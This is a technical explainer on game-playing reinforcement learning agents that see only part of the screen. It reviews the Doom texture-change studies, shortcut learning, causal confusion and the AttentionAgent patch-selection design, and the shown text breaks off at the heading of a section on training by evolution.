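# Restricted vision in game-playing agents and robustness to changed environments

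## Game-playing agents, restricted views and changed environments

Researchers call a program that plays video games an agent. Some agents choose their moves from only part of the picture on the screen. They may keep a few small squares of each frame, look through a movable window, see one point sharply and the area around it coarsely, or use a picture with the background blanked out. Researchers who restrict an agent's vision often claim that an agent that sees less will keep playing well when the game's appearance changes. Judging that claim requires knowing how agents learn from images, where in the agent vision can be restricted, and what differs between the old game and the new one.

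### From screen image to action

Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that runs in a loop. At each step the game is in some state. The agent receives an observation of that state, here usually an image. Its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, picks an action; the game returns a number, the reward, and moves to its next state. Training searches for a policy that makes the expected sum of future rewards as large as possible. Designers usually discount later rewards, so the quantity to maximise from step $t$ onward is

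$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,r_i\right],\qquad 0\le\gamma<1,$$

where $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly the future loses weight.

In *Investigating Deep Q-Network Agent Sensibility to Texture Changes on FPS Games*, Serafim, Nogueira and colleagues (2020) placed an agent at one side of a square room in the shooter Doom and a motionless monster at a random spot on the opposite side. The agent can step left, step right and shoot, in any combination, which makes eight possible actions. It loses 1 point for every step and 5 for every shot, and gains 100 for killing the monster. These points are its only instruction. An agent that starts with the monster straight ahead and fires at once scores 95.

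Their agent was a deep Q-network (DQN). Such a network takes in an image and puts out one number per action, the Q-value, which estimates the total discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes that action now and plays well afterwards. The training procedure compares this estimate with a target,

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

that is, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action $a'$ in the next state $s'$. It then adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared difference. Early in training the agent acts at random to gather experience; later it mostly takes the action with the highest Q-value. Other methods, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, update the weights differently but commonly use the same images and much the same network.

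That network is convolutional. In the Doom agent, it receives a greyscale image of 64 by 48 pixels. Its first layer has 32 filters, each 4 by 4 pixels, which slide across the image in steps of two pixels and measure how strongly each patch matches a pattern. A second layer of 64 filters does the same to the output of the first. The result is a grid of 14 by 10 positions with 64 numbers at each, or 8,960 in all. Every number feeds every unit of the next layer, from which the eight Q-values are computed. The network processes floor, ceiling and monster in the same way. The advantage is that the designer need not know in advance where on the screen the important things will appear, so one design works for dozens of games. Atari agents usually receive frames shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) keeps this convention in its rebuilt versions of the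 games. Stacking the last four frames to make motion visible brings the input to 28,224 numbers per step.

### Where a restriction sits and what it limits

A visual bottleneck is any part of an agent that lets only some of the image's content reach the controller, the part that chooses actions. The selector decides which region or content passes. Designers have tried restrictions that limit different things.

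| What the bottleneck limits | What reaches the controller | Typical form |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Some regions, and nothing from elsewhere | Patches (small squares cut from the image), a single glimpse, a crop around the player's figure |
| Resolution | The whole scene, sharp near one point and coarser away from it | Foveated input |
| Content | Certain kinds of thing, wherever they are | An object mask, which keeps detected objects and blanks the background |
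| Amount of information | Anything, up to a budget | A penalty in training on how much the controller's input reveals about the image |

Designs can combine these restrictions. For example, a movable retina that zooms out covers more area at lower resolution. The restrictions also remove different things. A crop around the player removes a decorative bird that stays far away, but an object mask may well keep it, since a bird is an object.

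The selector can choose part of the image before or after the agent reads it, and later comparisons depend on this order. AttentionAgent, which keeps ten patches of each frame, selects after reading, as does an agent with an object mask. In both, the whole frame enters the program, and the selector processes all of it and discards most of it. An agent with a glimpse or an artificial retina selects before reading. It picks a place to look, and pixels elsewhere do not enter the program at that step.

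Suppose something starts flashing in a corner of the screen. If an agent reads the whole screen before selecting part of it, the flashing can change its selection and therefore its action, even if the corner never mattered before. An agent that selects before reading is unaffected by anything outside its window, but it may also fail to see the ball. The same change to a game can therefore affect two agents differently even if their controllers receive equally small views.

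An agent that selects part of the screen before reading it also needs memory. In the standard formalism, a game is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a rule for how states follow one another and a distribution over starting states. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the partially observable version, which adds a set of observations and a function that produces an observation from each state. The policy then receives only the observation. In Pong, for example, a glimpse of the left half of the screen looks the same whether the ball is at the top right or the bottom right. The paddle should move in opposite directions in these two cases, so a rule that uses only the current view cannot be right in both.

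The remedy is to let the policy depend on the history. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) writes such a policy as $\pi(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, a_{1:t-1})$, the probability of action $a_t$ given all observations so far and all earlier actions. The earlier actions are included because a patch of blank wall means something different depending on whether the agent had just pointed its window left or right. In practice, designers use a recurrent network, which summarizes the history in a set of numbers that it updates at each step.

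An agent that reads the whole frame before selecting parts of it also gives its controller an incomplete view, so it may benefit from memory. It usually needs memory less, because its selector sees the whole next frame and can pick out the ball as soon as it matters. Even a single full frame omits part of the state, such as the direction in which the ball is moving.

### Four kinds of change

Kirk and colleagues sort test environments by the part of the formalism that varies. Of the 55 environments in their survey, 42 vary the states (in practice, mostly the starting arrangement), 29 the observations, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics. For restricted vision, "the observations" is too broad a class. A bottleneck can leave out a decoration, but it cannot leave out the ball. Dividing that class in two, and grouping changes of reward with changes of rules, gives four kinds of change:

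- Added or altered distractors, which are visible elements with no bearing on the task. In one version of the Doom room, moving coloured patterns cover the floor, walls and ceiling, while the monster looks as before.
- Altered appearance of relevant objects. In a version of Atari's Boxing, one boxer turns red and the other blue.
- New layouts or sizes. An agent trained in the first maze of Ms. Pac-Man has to play in a later one.
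- Altered rules or dynamics. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the cars stop at the edge of the screen and leave the road clear.

The three Atari examples come from Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*. The kinds sometimes overlap, and a lower score does not always mean a fragile agent. Delfosse and colleagues warn that some modifications change the objective, the difficulty or the best policy, which makes score comparisons ambiguous. The empty road in Freeway does not make the game harder, but the score of the PPO agent that Blüml and colleagues tested still fell from about 32 points to about 7.

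### Zero-shot transfer and retained score

Zero-shot transfer is performance in a changed environment without further training. Kirk and colleagues define it in terms of a context, such as a level number or a colour scheme, that stays fixed during an episode of play. The designer trains the agent on one set of contexts and measures its expected score on another, without using any experience from the test contexts in training. A recurrent policy may still adapt within an episode by updating its running summary without changing its weights.

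The simplest measure is the share of the original score that the agent retains:

$$\text{retained share}=\frac{\text{score in the changed game}}{\text{score in the original game}}.$$

Blüml and colleagues call this the game normalised score. Their PPO agent earned 3,174 points in the original maze of Ms. Pac-Man and 168 in the second maze, so it retained about 5% of its score.

The share of its original score that an agent retains can make a weak agent look robust. In a version of Breakout with a recoloured paddle and ball, an agent that received a list of object properties instead of an image scored 47 points, retaining 97% of its original 49. An agent that received object masks retained only 53%, dropping from 324 to 171, but still scored more than three times as much as the first agent in the recoloured game. This problem is particularly relevant to restricted vision, because an agent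 whose view is too restricted to play the original game well has few points to lose when the game changes. The retained share is therefore informative only alongside the original score.

The share of the score retained is also meaningful only if zero points means no skill, which is not true of many games. In the recoloured Boxing match, the PPO agent's score fell from 96 to −2, which gives a negative share with no sensible interpretation. A common remedy is to subtract the score of random play from both scores before dividing, although the result then depends on that baseline.

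### How fragile ordinary agents are: the Doom texture studies

Serafim and colleagues presented their Doom experiment in November 2020 at SBGames, the Brazilian symposium on computer games. They built four versions of the room with identical rules. Basic has the game's default textures. Caco differs from Basic only in the monster's body. Flat paints every surface a single colour and turns the monster into a dark blue rectangle. Animated has the default monster but moving patterns on the floor, walls and ceiling. They trained one DQN agent in each version, for 25 rounds of 200 episodes, and then tested each agent in all four versions with the same starting positions. A mean score of around 75 indicates near-perfect play, in which the agent walks straight to the monster and kills it with one shot.

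| Trained in | Basic | Caco | Flat | Animated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 75.96 | 30.59 | 73.35 | −152.01 |
| Caco | 15.29 | 80.01 | −103.23 | −233.39 |
| Flat | −239.87 | −240.92 | 77.17 | −224.08 |
| Animated | −67.57 | −117.82 | −104.91 | 70.33 |

Eleven of the twelve transfers failed, and only the one from Basic to Flat succeeded. In the reverse direction, the Flat agent stood still in the Basic room and never fired. Whether an agent transfers therefore depends on both how similar the two scenes are and which one it was trained in.

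The Basic agent's score of 30.59 in the Caco room also shows how retained shares can mislead. The share is 40% by plain division but 86% when measured from the −240 that an agent scores by doing nothing. The agent got its score by drifting left and right and firing constantly, hitting the monster by accident.

Basic and Caco differ only in the monster. Every other pairing changed several surfaces at once, so it was unclear which change had hurt the agents' performance. *Assessing the Robustness of Deep Q-Network Agents to Changes on Game Object Textures* (Serafim, Nogueira and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up at SBGames in October 2021, reused the same four agents without retraining and swapped textures object by object, with 200 episodes per test. The Basic agent scored 76.92 in its own room. With only the walls animated it scored 57.28, with only the ceiling −88.53, and with only the floor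 −152.02, slightly worse than with all three together (−140.79). The monster was the same throughout, so this is a pure distractor effect, and a bottleneck that kept information about the floor from reaching the controller might have prevented it.

The Flat agent failed for the opposite reason. Whatever the room looked like, it scored between 75 and 77 when the monster was the dark rectangle and around −240 when the monster had its original body. It was already ignoring the background, so blanking the background out would not have helped it. The same restriction could help the other agent, even though the two shared a network design and a training method.

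The follow-up also blended scenes pixel by pixel. As the monster changed into its Caco form in steps of a quarter, the Basic agent's score fell gradually from 76.92 to 68.14, 51.58, 48.54 and finally 29.46. With the Animated room blended in, the same agent still scored 73.15 at the halfway point but fell to −133.25 at three quarters. Testing at only one strength of distraction could therefore have made this agent look either robust or unable to cope.

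The evidence is narrow. Each scene had only one trained agent, so chance in training may account for some of the pattern, and the task is tiny. Neither study included an agent with restricted vision. Each agent was also trained on only one set of textures, and more varied training might help without restricting vision. The 2020 study describes earlier work by Chaplot and Lample, whose Doom agents coped with unfamiliar textures after training on many random ones. Later studies found similar fragility in Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) found that even IMPALA, the most robust of their pixel-based agents, lost more than half its score on 10 of 15 altered games, and Delfosse and colleagues still saw drops under most modifications in 2026.

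## Why seeing less might help an agent transfer, and when it would not

In the Doom room, moving patterns on the floor ruined an agent's aim, although the floor had nothing to do with where the monster stood. A visual bottleneck might have prevented this by keeping the patterns from reaching the controller or by leaving the agent fewer misleading features to learn from. Both mechanisms work only under conditions that many games and bottlenecks do not meet.

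### The invariance argument

An observation $o=(r,x)$ consists of the relevant content $r$, such as a ball and a paddle, and everything else, $x$, such as the colour of the sky. The bottleneck turns the observation into $b(r,x)$, and the controller applies its policy $\pi$ to the result.

1. What passes the bottleneck depends only on the relevant content, so $b(r,x)=b(r,x')$ for any two versions $x$ and $x'$ of the rest.
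2. The controller receives nothing except what passes the bottleneck.
3. Therefore $\pi(b(r,x))=\pi(b(r,x'))$, and changing the irrelevant content cannot change the action.

The conclusion holds for any controller and any change to $x$. It also extends from a single action to a whole game if the irrelevant content does not affect how the game runs, because the same actions then lead to the same states and the same final score.

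In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) formalise this for games with many levels. They write the image in level $\theta$ as $h(f(s),g_\theta(s))$, where $s$ is the state of the game, $f$ produces the features that work the same way in every level, $g_\theta$ produces those that vary between levels, and $h$ combines the two into one image. A policy whose actions do not depend on $g_\theta$ earns the same reward in every level, so its generalisation gap (the average score in the training levels minus the average over all levels) is zero.

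The first step requires what the controller receives to be independent of $x$. A designer can guarantee that the controller receives little, but this does not guarantee independence, because an irrelevant change can alter the selection, as with the flashing corner. If an agent keeps the ten highest-scoring patches and a new decoration scores third, the controller still receives ten patches, but the patch that used to come tenth drops out, and that patch may have shown the ball. The selector must therefore be unaffected by the change, and AttentionAgent's selector is affected when noise fills the background of its race track.

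If designers blank a fixed region of the screen, changes in that region cannot alter the image the agent receives. A learned selector does not guarantee this, because it protects the controller from the changes it scores low, and only a test can show which changes those are.

Even a bottleneck that is perfectly invariant to $x$ may be useless, because it also has to let through enough of $r$ to determine a good action. An agent that receives a blank image at every step satisfies the first step of the argument but cannot play. Invariance to $x$ also doesn't help when something else changes. Giving the monster a new body or changing the maze alters $r$. If the game reverses its controls without changing the images, the agent will keep choosing the old actions, which are now wrong.

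The details that are irrelevant also differ between games. A bottleneck that removes colour protects an agent against recoloured scenery, but in Ms. Pac-Man a ghost's colour shows whether it is safe to touch. Kirk and colleagues point out more generally that a method that improves generalisation in some settings could harm it in others.

### Fewer inputs, fewer accidental matches

The statistical argument concerns training. Imagine a game with ten training levels, each with one decisive moment at which the agent must go left or right. Call any yes-or-no property of the picture a cue, for example whether a certain pixel is bright. A cue that has nothing to do with the task matches the right move in a given level with probability 1/2, and in all ten levels with probability 1/1,024. With $m$ independent cues of this kind, the chance that at least one matches in every level is

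$$1-\left(1-2^{-10}\right)^m .$$

The chance that at least one irrelevant cue happens to match the correct action in all ten training levels is about 2% with 20 cues and about 62% with 1,000. An agent that follows such a cue plays the training levels perfectly, so the problem can't be detected from its reward. In an eleventh level, the cue has only a 50% chance of being right.

The figures are, if anything, too low, because a network can reverse a cue that is always wrong and use it just as well. Counting those cues raises the chances to about 4% and 86%. However, neighbouring pixels tend to brighten and darken together, so a frame holds fewer independent cues than pixels, which lowers the chances.

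Adding training levels has the same effect as removing inputs. With 20 levels instead of ten, the chance that at least one of 1,000 cues matches in every level falls from 62% to about 0.1%. This approach doesn't require hiding anything from the agent, so an agent with restricted vision also needs to outperform one with full vision trained on more varied levels.

The chance of an accidental match depends on how many cues training could have chosen from, which may be far more than the controller receives at any one step. The 2% figure applies if a designer crops the image to 20 cues before training starts. But if a selector learns which 20 of 1,000 cues to pass on, all 1,000 were candidates during training, and the selector can pass on an accidental match.

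Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a more general version. Let $Z$ be the set of numbers that the policy's network extracts from the image, $L$ the set of training levels, $|L|$ their number, and $I(Z;L)$ the mutual information between them, meaning how much $Z$ reveals about which level the agent is in. If the total reward that can follow from any state always lies between $-D/2$ and $D/2$, then

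$$\text{generalisation gap}\le\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\,I(Z;L)} .$$

With ten equally common levels and a $Z$ that identifies the level completely, the information is $\ln 10\approx 2.3$ and the bound is about $0.68D$. The bound halves if the information is cut to a quarter, or if the number of levels quadruples while the information stays the same. Garcin and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The agent might learn that three objects on the line mean level 1, and that it should reject the triangle in level 1, which works only in training.

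The bound only partly supports the case for bottlenecks. It limits how large the gap can be but does not predict its size, and it covers new levels drawn from the same source as the training levels, not a game whose appearance has changed since training. Garcin and colleagues also show that a good policy often cannot reduce the information to zero. If one level has more defective parts than another, how often the agent chooses "reject" reveals something about the level. Restricting vision is also not the only way to reduce this information. In a PPO agent, one part picks actions and another estimates future reward. When Garcin and colleagues gave the action part its own image-processing network instead of a shared one, the information about the level in that part fell by 20% on Procgen, a set of games with computer-generated levels. Both parts still received the whole screen.

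Song and colleagues found a case of this kind in the commercial game Sonic the Hedgehog. They trained agents on 47 levels, rewarding them for moving right, and tested them on 11 others. Maps of which pixels most affected the agents' choices highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner, along with clouds and other scenery. A level runs the same way each time, so the timer reading correlates with progress through it. An agent that received only the scoreboard could still reach the training target of 5,000 points. When they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one convolutional network, NatureCNN, and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another, IMPALA.

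That is direct evidence that hiding something can help, since only the rectangle differed. However, the gain is about a tenth, and a person chose what to cover after seeing what the agents relied on.

The same researchers varied the number of irrelevant inputs in a simpler control problem with linear policies. The generalisation gap grew roughly with the square root of that number, so four times as many irrelevant inputs about doubled it. Reducing the inputs is different from shrinking the network, and in many of their tests larger networks generalised better. They also showed three convolutional networks only the irrelevant half of the picture. The smallest, NatureCNN, with about 600,000 weights, could memorise 30 levels, while the largest, with about 823,000, could not memorise two.

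### When the best cue in training is the wrong one

Both arguments treat misleading cues as noise that a smaller view makes rarer. Suppose instead that one misleading cue is very reliable during training. A causal cue, such as the direction of the ball, indicates the right move 95% of the time, while a coincidental cue, such as the position of another object that usually moves with the ball, indicates it 98% of the time. After the game changes, the coincidental cue is right only 50% of the time, but the causal cue is still right 95% of the time.

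An agent that may use only one cue maximises its training reward by using the coincidental one, and its accuracy falls from 98% to 50% when the environment changes. The restriction is not the cause, because an agent with both cues does no better. When the two cues disagree, its best policy in training is to follow the coincidental one, which is more reliable there. A second causal cue would help. If it is also right 95% of the time and the three cues' errors are independent, the best rule in training is to follow the majority, so the agent follows the two causal cues whenever they agree, even if the coincidental cue differs.

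| What the agent uses | Right in training | Right after the change |
|---|---|---|
| The coincidental cue alone | 98% | 50% |
| The causal cue alone | 95% | 95% |
| Both, with the best rule for training | 98% | 50% |
| The coincidental cue and two causal cues, by majority | 99.6% | 95% |

A tight bottleneck can thus remove the redundancy that would have let the agent cope with a changed environment. It helps if it excludes the coincidental cue, but the selector cannot learn to do that from training reward, because excluding the cue lowers training performance by three percentage points. The knowledge of which cue to exclude has to come from another source, such as a designer's judgement or experience of a game in which the two cues no longer coincide.

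de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, produced the effect in Atari games. In imitation learning a network learns to copy the recorded actions of an expert. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations of Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, but in one condition they printed a symbol for the expert's previous action on each frame. Experts often repeat an action, so the symbol is a good predictor. In Pong, the network with the symbol predicted unseen expert moves more accurately than the network without it, and yet it scored lower when it played. Across the tasks, the extra information meant that the network needed many more demonstrations to play as well, or never did.

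The result should be applied to reinforcement learning with care. A network trained by copying first encounters its own previous actions when it starts to play, whereas a reinforcement learner has encountered them throughout training and has been penalised for any bad habit of repeating them. But the result still suggests a problem for agents with a glimpse, because they need a memory of past views and actions. De Haan and colleagues cite earlier driving experiments by Wang and colleagues in Grand Theft Auto V, in which a network that received the car's past path averaged 6.5 collisions, against 3.4 for one that did not. A narrow view may therefore remove some misleading cues but introduce others by forcing the agent to rely on its history.

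Their remedy was to test which inputs to hide. They trained one network to play with any subset of its inputs masked, then chose the best mask either by trying different masks in the game or by asking the expert about disputed situations. Both methods used evidence that was not in the demonstrations.

### Why networks rely on easy features

In the two-cue example, the agent chose the cue that was more reliable in training, but neural networks do not always do this. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right answer in training, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They call a feature a shortcut if it is more available but less predictive than the feature that defines the task.

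They built artificial classification problems in which they could separately set how often a feature was right and how strong its signal was. When two features were each right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the one with the stronger signal. If that signal was strong enough, networks relied on it even when it was right less often than the alternative. Deeper networks showed more of this bias. They also proved that, in a simplified two-layer network, the bias arises with a standard nonlinear unit and vanishes when the network is purely linear. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, had already found that an image classifier relied on an easy feature that was right 80% of the time over a harder one that was right 90% of the time.

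Size on the screen is one thing that makes a feature more available to a network. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square in each image and let the colour of each indicate the answer. A standard image network relied on the circle when it was the larger shape, even when the square was the better guide. This matters for games, where the ball may cover a few pixels and the background thousands.

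It also gives the best theoretical reason to expect some benefit from masks and crops. In a set of bird photographs, the network relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on birds shown against the "wrong" scenery. A bottleneck of this kind removes the cues that a network would otherwise pick up first, as well as reducing the total number of cues.

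Masking the background may not be enough, because other shortcuts can remain. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) describes a second shortcut in similar bird photographs, which is that most of the training birds were land birds. Masking the background would not remove that shortcut. In games, an object mask leaves other objects in view, and some Pong agents follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

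These experiments used still images and fixed answers. A game agent's actions affect which situations it learns from, so the size of the bias may differ. The bias also varies with the type of network. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained two types on puzzles in which the answer depends on whether an odd number of certain hidden bits is switched on. Longer strings of bits make the feature harder to extract. Transformers, which are built around attention, coped better with unreliable features but struggled to learn hard ones, even when they were reliable. Plain layered networks showed the reverse pattern. The transformers had about 35 times as many weights and different training settings, so the contrast may not come from the design alone.

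### Inattentional blindness

Some designers also appeal to human vision. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain sight because one is attending to something else. The psychologists Arien Mack and Irvin Rock gave a 1998 book that title. In the best-known demonstration, a film by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, many viewers counting basketball passes overlook a person in a gorilla suit.

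Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020) begin *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* by saying that a brain engaged in a demanding task gives most of its attention to relevant elements and is temporarily blind to other signals. They built their agent, AttentionAgent, to discard all but its highest-scoring patches for the same reason. In *Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020), Tang and Ha attribute the agent's ability to cope with altered games simply to its ability to "not see details" that can confuse it.

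The analogy is weaker than it looks because people miss what they do not attend to, whether or not it matters. Missing the gorilla is harmless because the viewers' task is to count passes, but the same narrow attention could also have hidden a fire at the back of the room. In a game, the equivalent would be failing to notice a new kind of enemy, or a familiar one in a new colour. The human case therefore illustrates the harm of selective attention as much as its benefit.

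Tang and colleagues chose their tests so that this cost would hardly show. They required that no modification change the core task or cause a critical loss of information. They put a red blob where it would cover little of the road, and floating text in a Doom room where it would hide nothing important. They acknowledge that the modifications suited attention-based methods and left the objects of interest unaltered. They write that if those objects changed, their agent might do as badly as agents without the restriction, or worse.

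### What a fair test needs

A test of restricted vision should compare agents that differ only in what they can see. The Sonic experiment does this, as do the Atari tests by Blüml and colleagues, who kept the PPO training method and varied the input. AttentionAgent differs from the PPO agent it was compared with in far more than its view. An evolutionary search set AttentionAgent's 3,667 parameters, while PPO used gradients to train about 446,000. Any of these differences could affect transfer.

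Agents with restricted and full vision must be matched carefully, because a smaller image usually means a smaller network, and network size has its own effects. Blanking the hidden pixels avoids this problem by keeping the input the same size. If the selector is learned, another useful control is an agent that passes on the same number of regions but picks them at random or always from the same places. If this agent transfers equally well, the gain comes from passing on less of the image rather than from learning which regions to select.

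The test should also cover all four kinds of change: distractors, the appearance of relevant objects, layouts, and rules. Under the invariance argument, restricted vision should help only with changes to distractors, so a study that changes only distractors tests it where it is most likely to succeed. Kirk and colleagues classify the altered versions of AttentionAgent's two games as changing only the observations.

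Finally, researchers need to train each agent several times from scratch. Chance partly determines which coincidences an agent learns, so two runs of the same design can differ widely. In the Sonic experiment, the standard deviation between runs was 40 points. With a single run of each version, the difference between them would have a standard deviation of about 57 points, so the 89-point gain with NatureCNN could easily have been luck. With five runs of each, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages falls to about 25. Playing more episodes with one trained agent does not solve this. Tang and colleagues tested a trained agent over 100 episodes of each altered game, which averages out luck in the tracks and fireballs it meets but not luck in how its training turned out.

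## Choosing ten patches: how AttentionAgent works

AttentionAgent reduces each frame of a game to the positions of ten small patches, and its controller chooses every move from those positions. Tang and colleagues, then at Google, presented it in 2020 at a conference on evolutionary computation. They wanted to show that evolutionary search can train a very small agent to play from images, and that people can follow the agent's decisions by looking at the patches it picks.

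### The two games

In CarRacing, the agent drives a car, seen from above, counter-clockwise around a randomly generated closed track. At each step it sets the steering, the accelerator and the brake. It loses 0.1 points per step and gains $1000/n$ points for each of the track's $n$ tiles that it visits. The episode ends when the car has visited every tile or after 1,000 steps. A car that finishes in 860 steps scores $1000-86=914$. The game counts as solved when an agent averages more than 900 over 100 consecutive test episodes. This is a strict standard, because an episode with even one missed tile runs for all 1,000 steps and scores below 900. According to Pinto (2025), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects*, a car that strays far off the track also loses 100 points and the episode ends.

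DoomTakeCover uses the same shooter as the texture studies, but the agent cannot shoot. It stands near one wall of a rectangular room while monsters appear at random along the opposite wall and throw fireballs at it. It can move left, move right or stand still, and it earns 1 point for each step it survives, up to 2,100. The game counts as solved if the agent averages more than 750 points over 100 episodes.

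### Cutting up the frame

The agent first shrinks the frame to 96 by 96 pixels in colour. It then slides a window of 7 by 7 pixels across the image in steps of four pixels and cuts out a patch at each stop. The number of patches is

$$N=\left(\left\lfloor\frac{96-7}{4}\right\rfloor+1\right)^2=23^2=529 .$$

Neighbouring patches overlap by three pixels, so an object that crosses the edge of one patch usually lies more fully inside the next. Each patch has 49 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 147 numbers.

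### How the patches vote

The selector uses self-attention, a calculation that compares every element of an input with every other. It is best known from transformers, the networks behind modern language models. The selector multiplies each patch's 147 numbers by two sets of weights. One set produces four numbers called the key, and the other produces four numbers called the query. If $X$ is the table of all patches, with one patch per row, and $W_k$ and $W_q$ are the two sets of weights, the attention matrix is

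$$A=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(XW_k)(XW_q)^{\top}}{\sqrt{147}}\right).$$

(The selector also adds a small constant to each key and query number, which the formula leaves out.) The product compares the key of each patch with the query of every patch and gives a 529 by 529 table of scores. Dividing by $\sqrt{147}$ keeps the scores from growing too large merely because each patch contains many numbers. The softmax then turns each row of scores $s_{i1},\dots,s_{iN}$ into positive shares that add up to 1:

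$$A_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l} e^{s_{il}}} .$$

Tang and colleagues interpret the result as a vote. Each patch has one vote, which it can split among all the patches, including itself. Row $i$ contains the shares patch $i$ gives, and column $j$ contains the shares patch $j$ receives. The importance of patch $j$ is the sum of its column, $\sum_i A_{ij}$. With 529 votes in total, the average patch receives one. The agent keeps only the ten patches with the most votes.

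For example, suppose a CarRacing frame has only three patches, and each key and query is a single number. The grass has key 1 and query 0, the road edge has key 2 and query 1, and a red-and-white corner marker has key 0 and query 2. If we leave out the division, the grass's score for the corner marker is the grass's key times the marker's query, $1\times 2=2$. The three scores in the grass's row are 0, 1 and 2, and the softmax turns them into shares of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665.

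| Vote cast by | For grass | For road edge | For corner marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 |
| Road edge | 0.016 | 0.117 | 0.867 |
| Corner marker | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| **Total received** | **0.439** | **0.695** | **1.865** |

An agent that keeps only one patch selects the corner marker. Suppose an advertisement covers the grass, and the new patch has the same key as the grass but a query of 3. The advertisement receives 1.865 votes, while the marker drops to 0.695 and the road edge to 0.439. The agent now selects the advertisement, although neither the marker nor the road has changed.

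A patch's importance thus depends on the whole frame. A new object can draw votes away from other patches, and it also changes the vote of the patch it appears in. Changing the entire background changes hundreds of votes.

An ordinary transformer would use $A$ to blend the patches into weighted averages, a form of soft attention, whereas AttentionAgent uses it only to rank them. Unlike an ordinary transformer, the selector also receives no information about where each patch lies, so identical patches always get the same number of votes. It has no memory and receives no feedback from the controller. Tang and colleagues note that descriptions of human attention usually include such feedback, which lets a person's current goal direct what they look for. AttentionAgent ranks the patches afresh in each frame, and its controller cannot direct the selector to keep following one particular fireball.

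### What reaches the controller

For each selected patch, the controller receives the coordinates of its centre, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Ten patches give 20 numbers, compared with 27,648 in the shrunken frame. The patches cover at most 490 of the frame's 9,216 pixels, or about 5%, and less where they overlap. The selector processes the contents of every patch in the frame, but the controller does not receive them, so a fireball and a piece of wall in the same place would give it identical coordinates.

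Tang and colleagues pass the controller only the positions of the patches, for simplicity. They list a patch's colour histogram and the output of a small convolutional network as alternatives. It seems surprising that positions are enough. Their explanation is that the selector and the controller train together. If the selector reliably picks fireballs, the controller can treat the coordinates it receives as those of fireballs. Pinto describes this as an implicit agreement between the two parts and points out that rank can also carry information. If the selector always puts one kind of thing first and another second, the controller can tell them apart by their order.

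Repainting the background therefore affects the controller only if it changes which patches rank in the top ten or what order they rank in. The controller then receives different positions, with no sign that anything is wrong.

To follow movement, the controller uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that learns how much of its stored information to keep, replace and use at each step. Tang and Ha compare this to a baseball batter following the ball over time to predict where it will be. They chose an LSTM over the usual method of stacking several recent frames because the useful span of time differs from game to game. The LSTM has only 16 units. A final layer turns their output into three numbers, which set the steering, accelerator and brake in CarRacing or choose among the three moves in DoomTakeCover.

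### Counting the parameters

Most of the agent's 3,667 parameters belong to the controller. Tang and colleagues count 2,483 in the LSTM and final layer together, which Pinto splits into 2,432 for the LSTM and 51 for the final layer.

| Part | How the number arises | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | 147 × 4 weights and 4 constants | 592 |
| Queries | 147 × 4 weights and 4 constants | 592 |
| LSTM | 4 × 16 × (20 + 16) weights and 128 constants | 2,432 |
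| Final layer | 16 × 3 weights and 3 constants | 51 |
| **Total** | | **3,667** |

The selector is small because all 529 patches share the same weights. Its 1,184 parameters generate an attention matrix with 279,841 entries. Tang and colleagues call this an indirect encoding, by analogy with a genome that specifies a much larger body. However, the selector can produce only some of the possible matrices, because each comparison uses only four numbers per patch.

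The AttentionAgent paper also claims that its agent needs at least 1,000 times fewer parameters than existing methods. That is true compared with the largest agents in the paper's comparison, which have about 4.7 million parameters, but the PPO agent has only about 122 times as many as AttentionAgent.

### Why gradients do not work here

PPO and DQN agents learn by gradients. Training calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the result, then moves every weight a little in the direction that improves the result. This requires small changes in the weights to have small but measurable effects.

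Ranking the patches and discarding all but ten breaks that requirement. Suppose the patch in tenth place has 4.1 votes and the one in eleventh place has 3.8. A slight change to a key weight might turn these into 4.09 and 3.81. The same patches are still selected, and their coordinates don't change because the grid is fixed. The controller therefore receives the same input, and the gradient for that weight is zero. A large enough change makes the two patches swap places. One pair of coordinates then jumps to another part of the screen, and the gradient does not exist at that point. Gradient training could therefore adjust the controller but not the selector.

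Tang and colleagues mention an earlier Atari agent with hard attention that got around this problem by picking its regions through random sampling, but it needed a separate training procedure for them. Tang and colleagues trained AttentionAgent without gradients instead.

### Training by evolution

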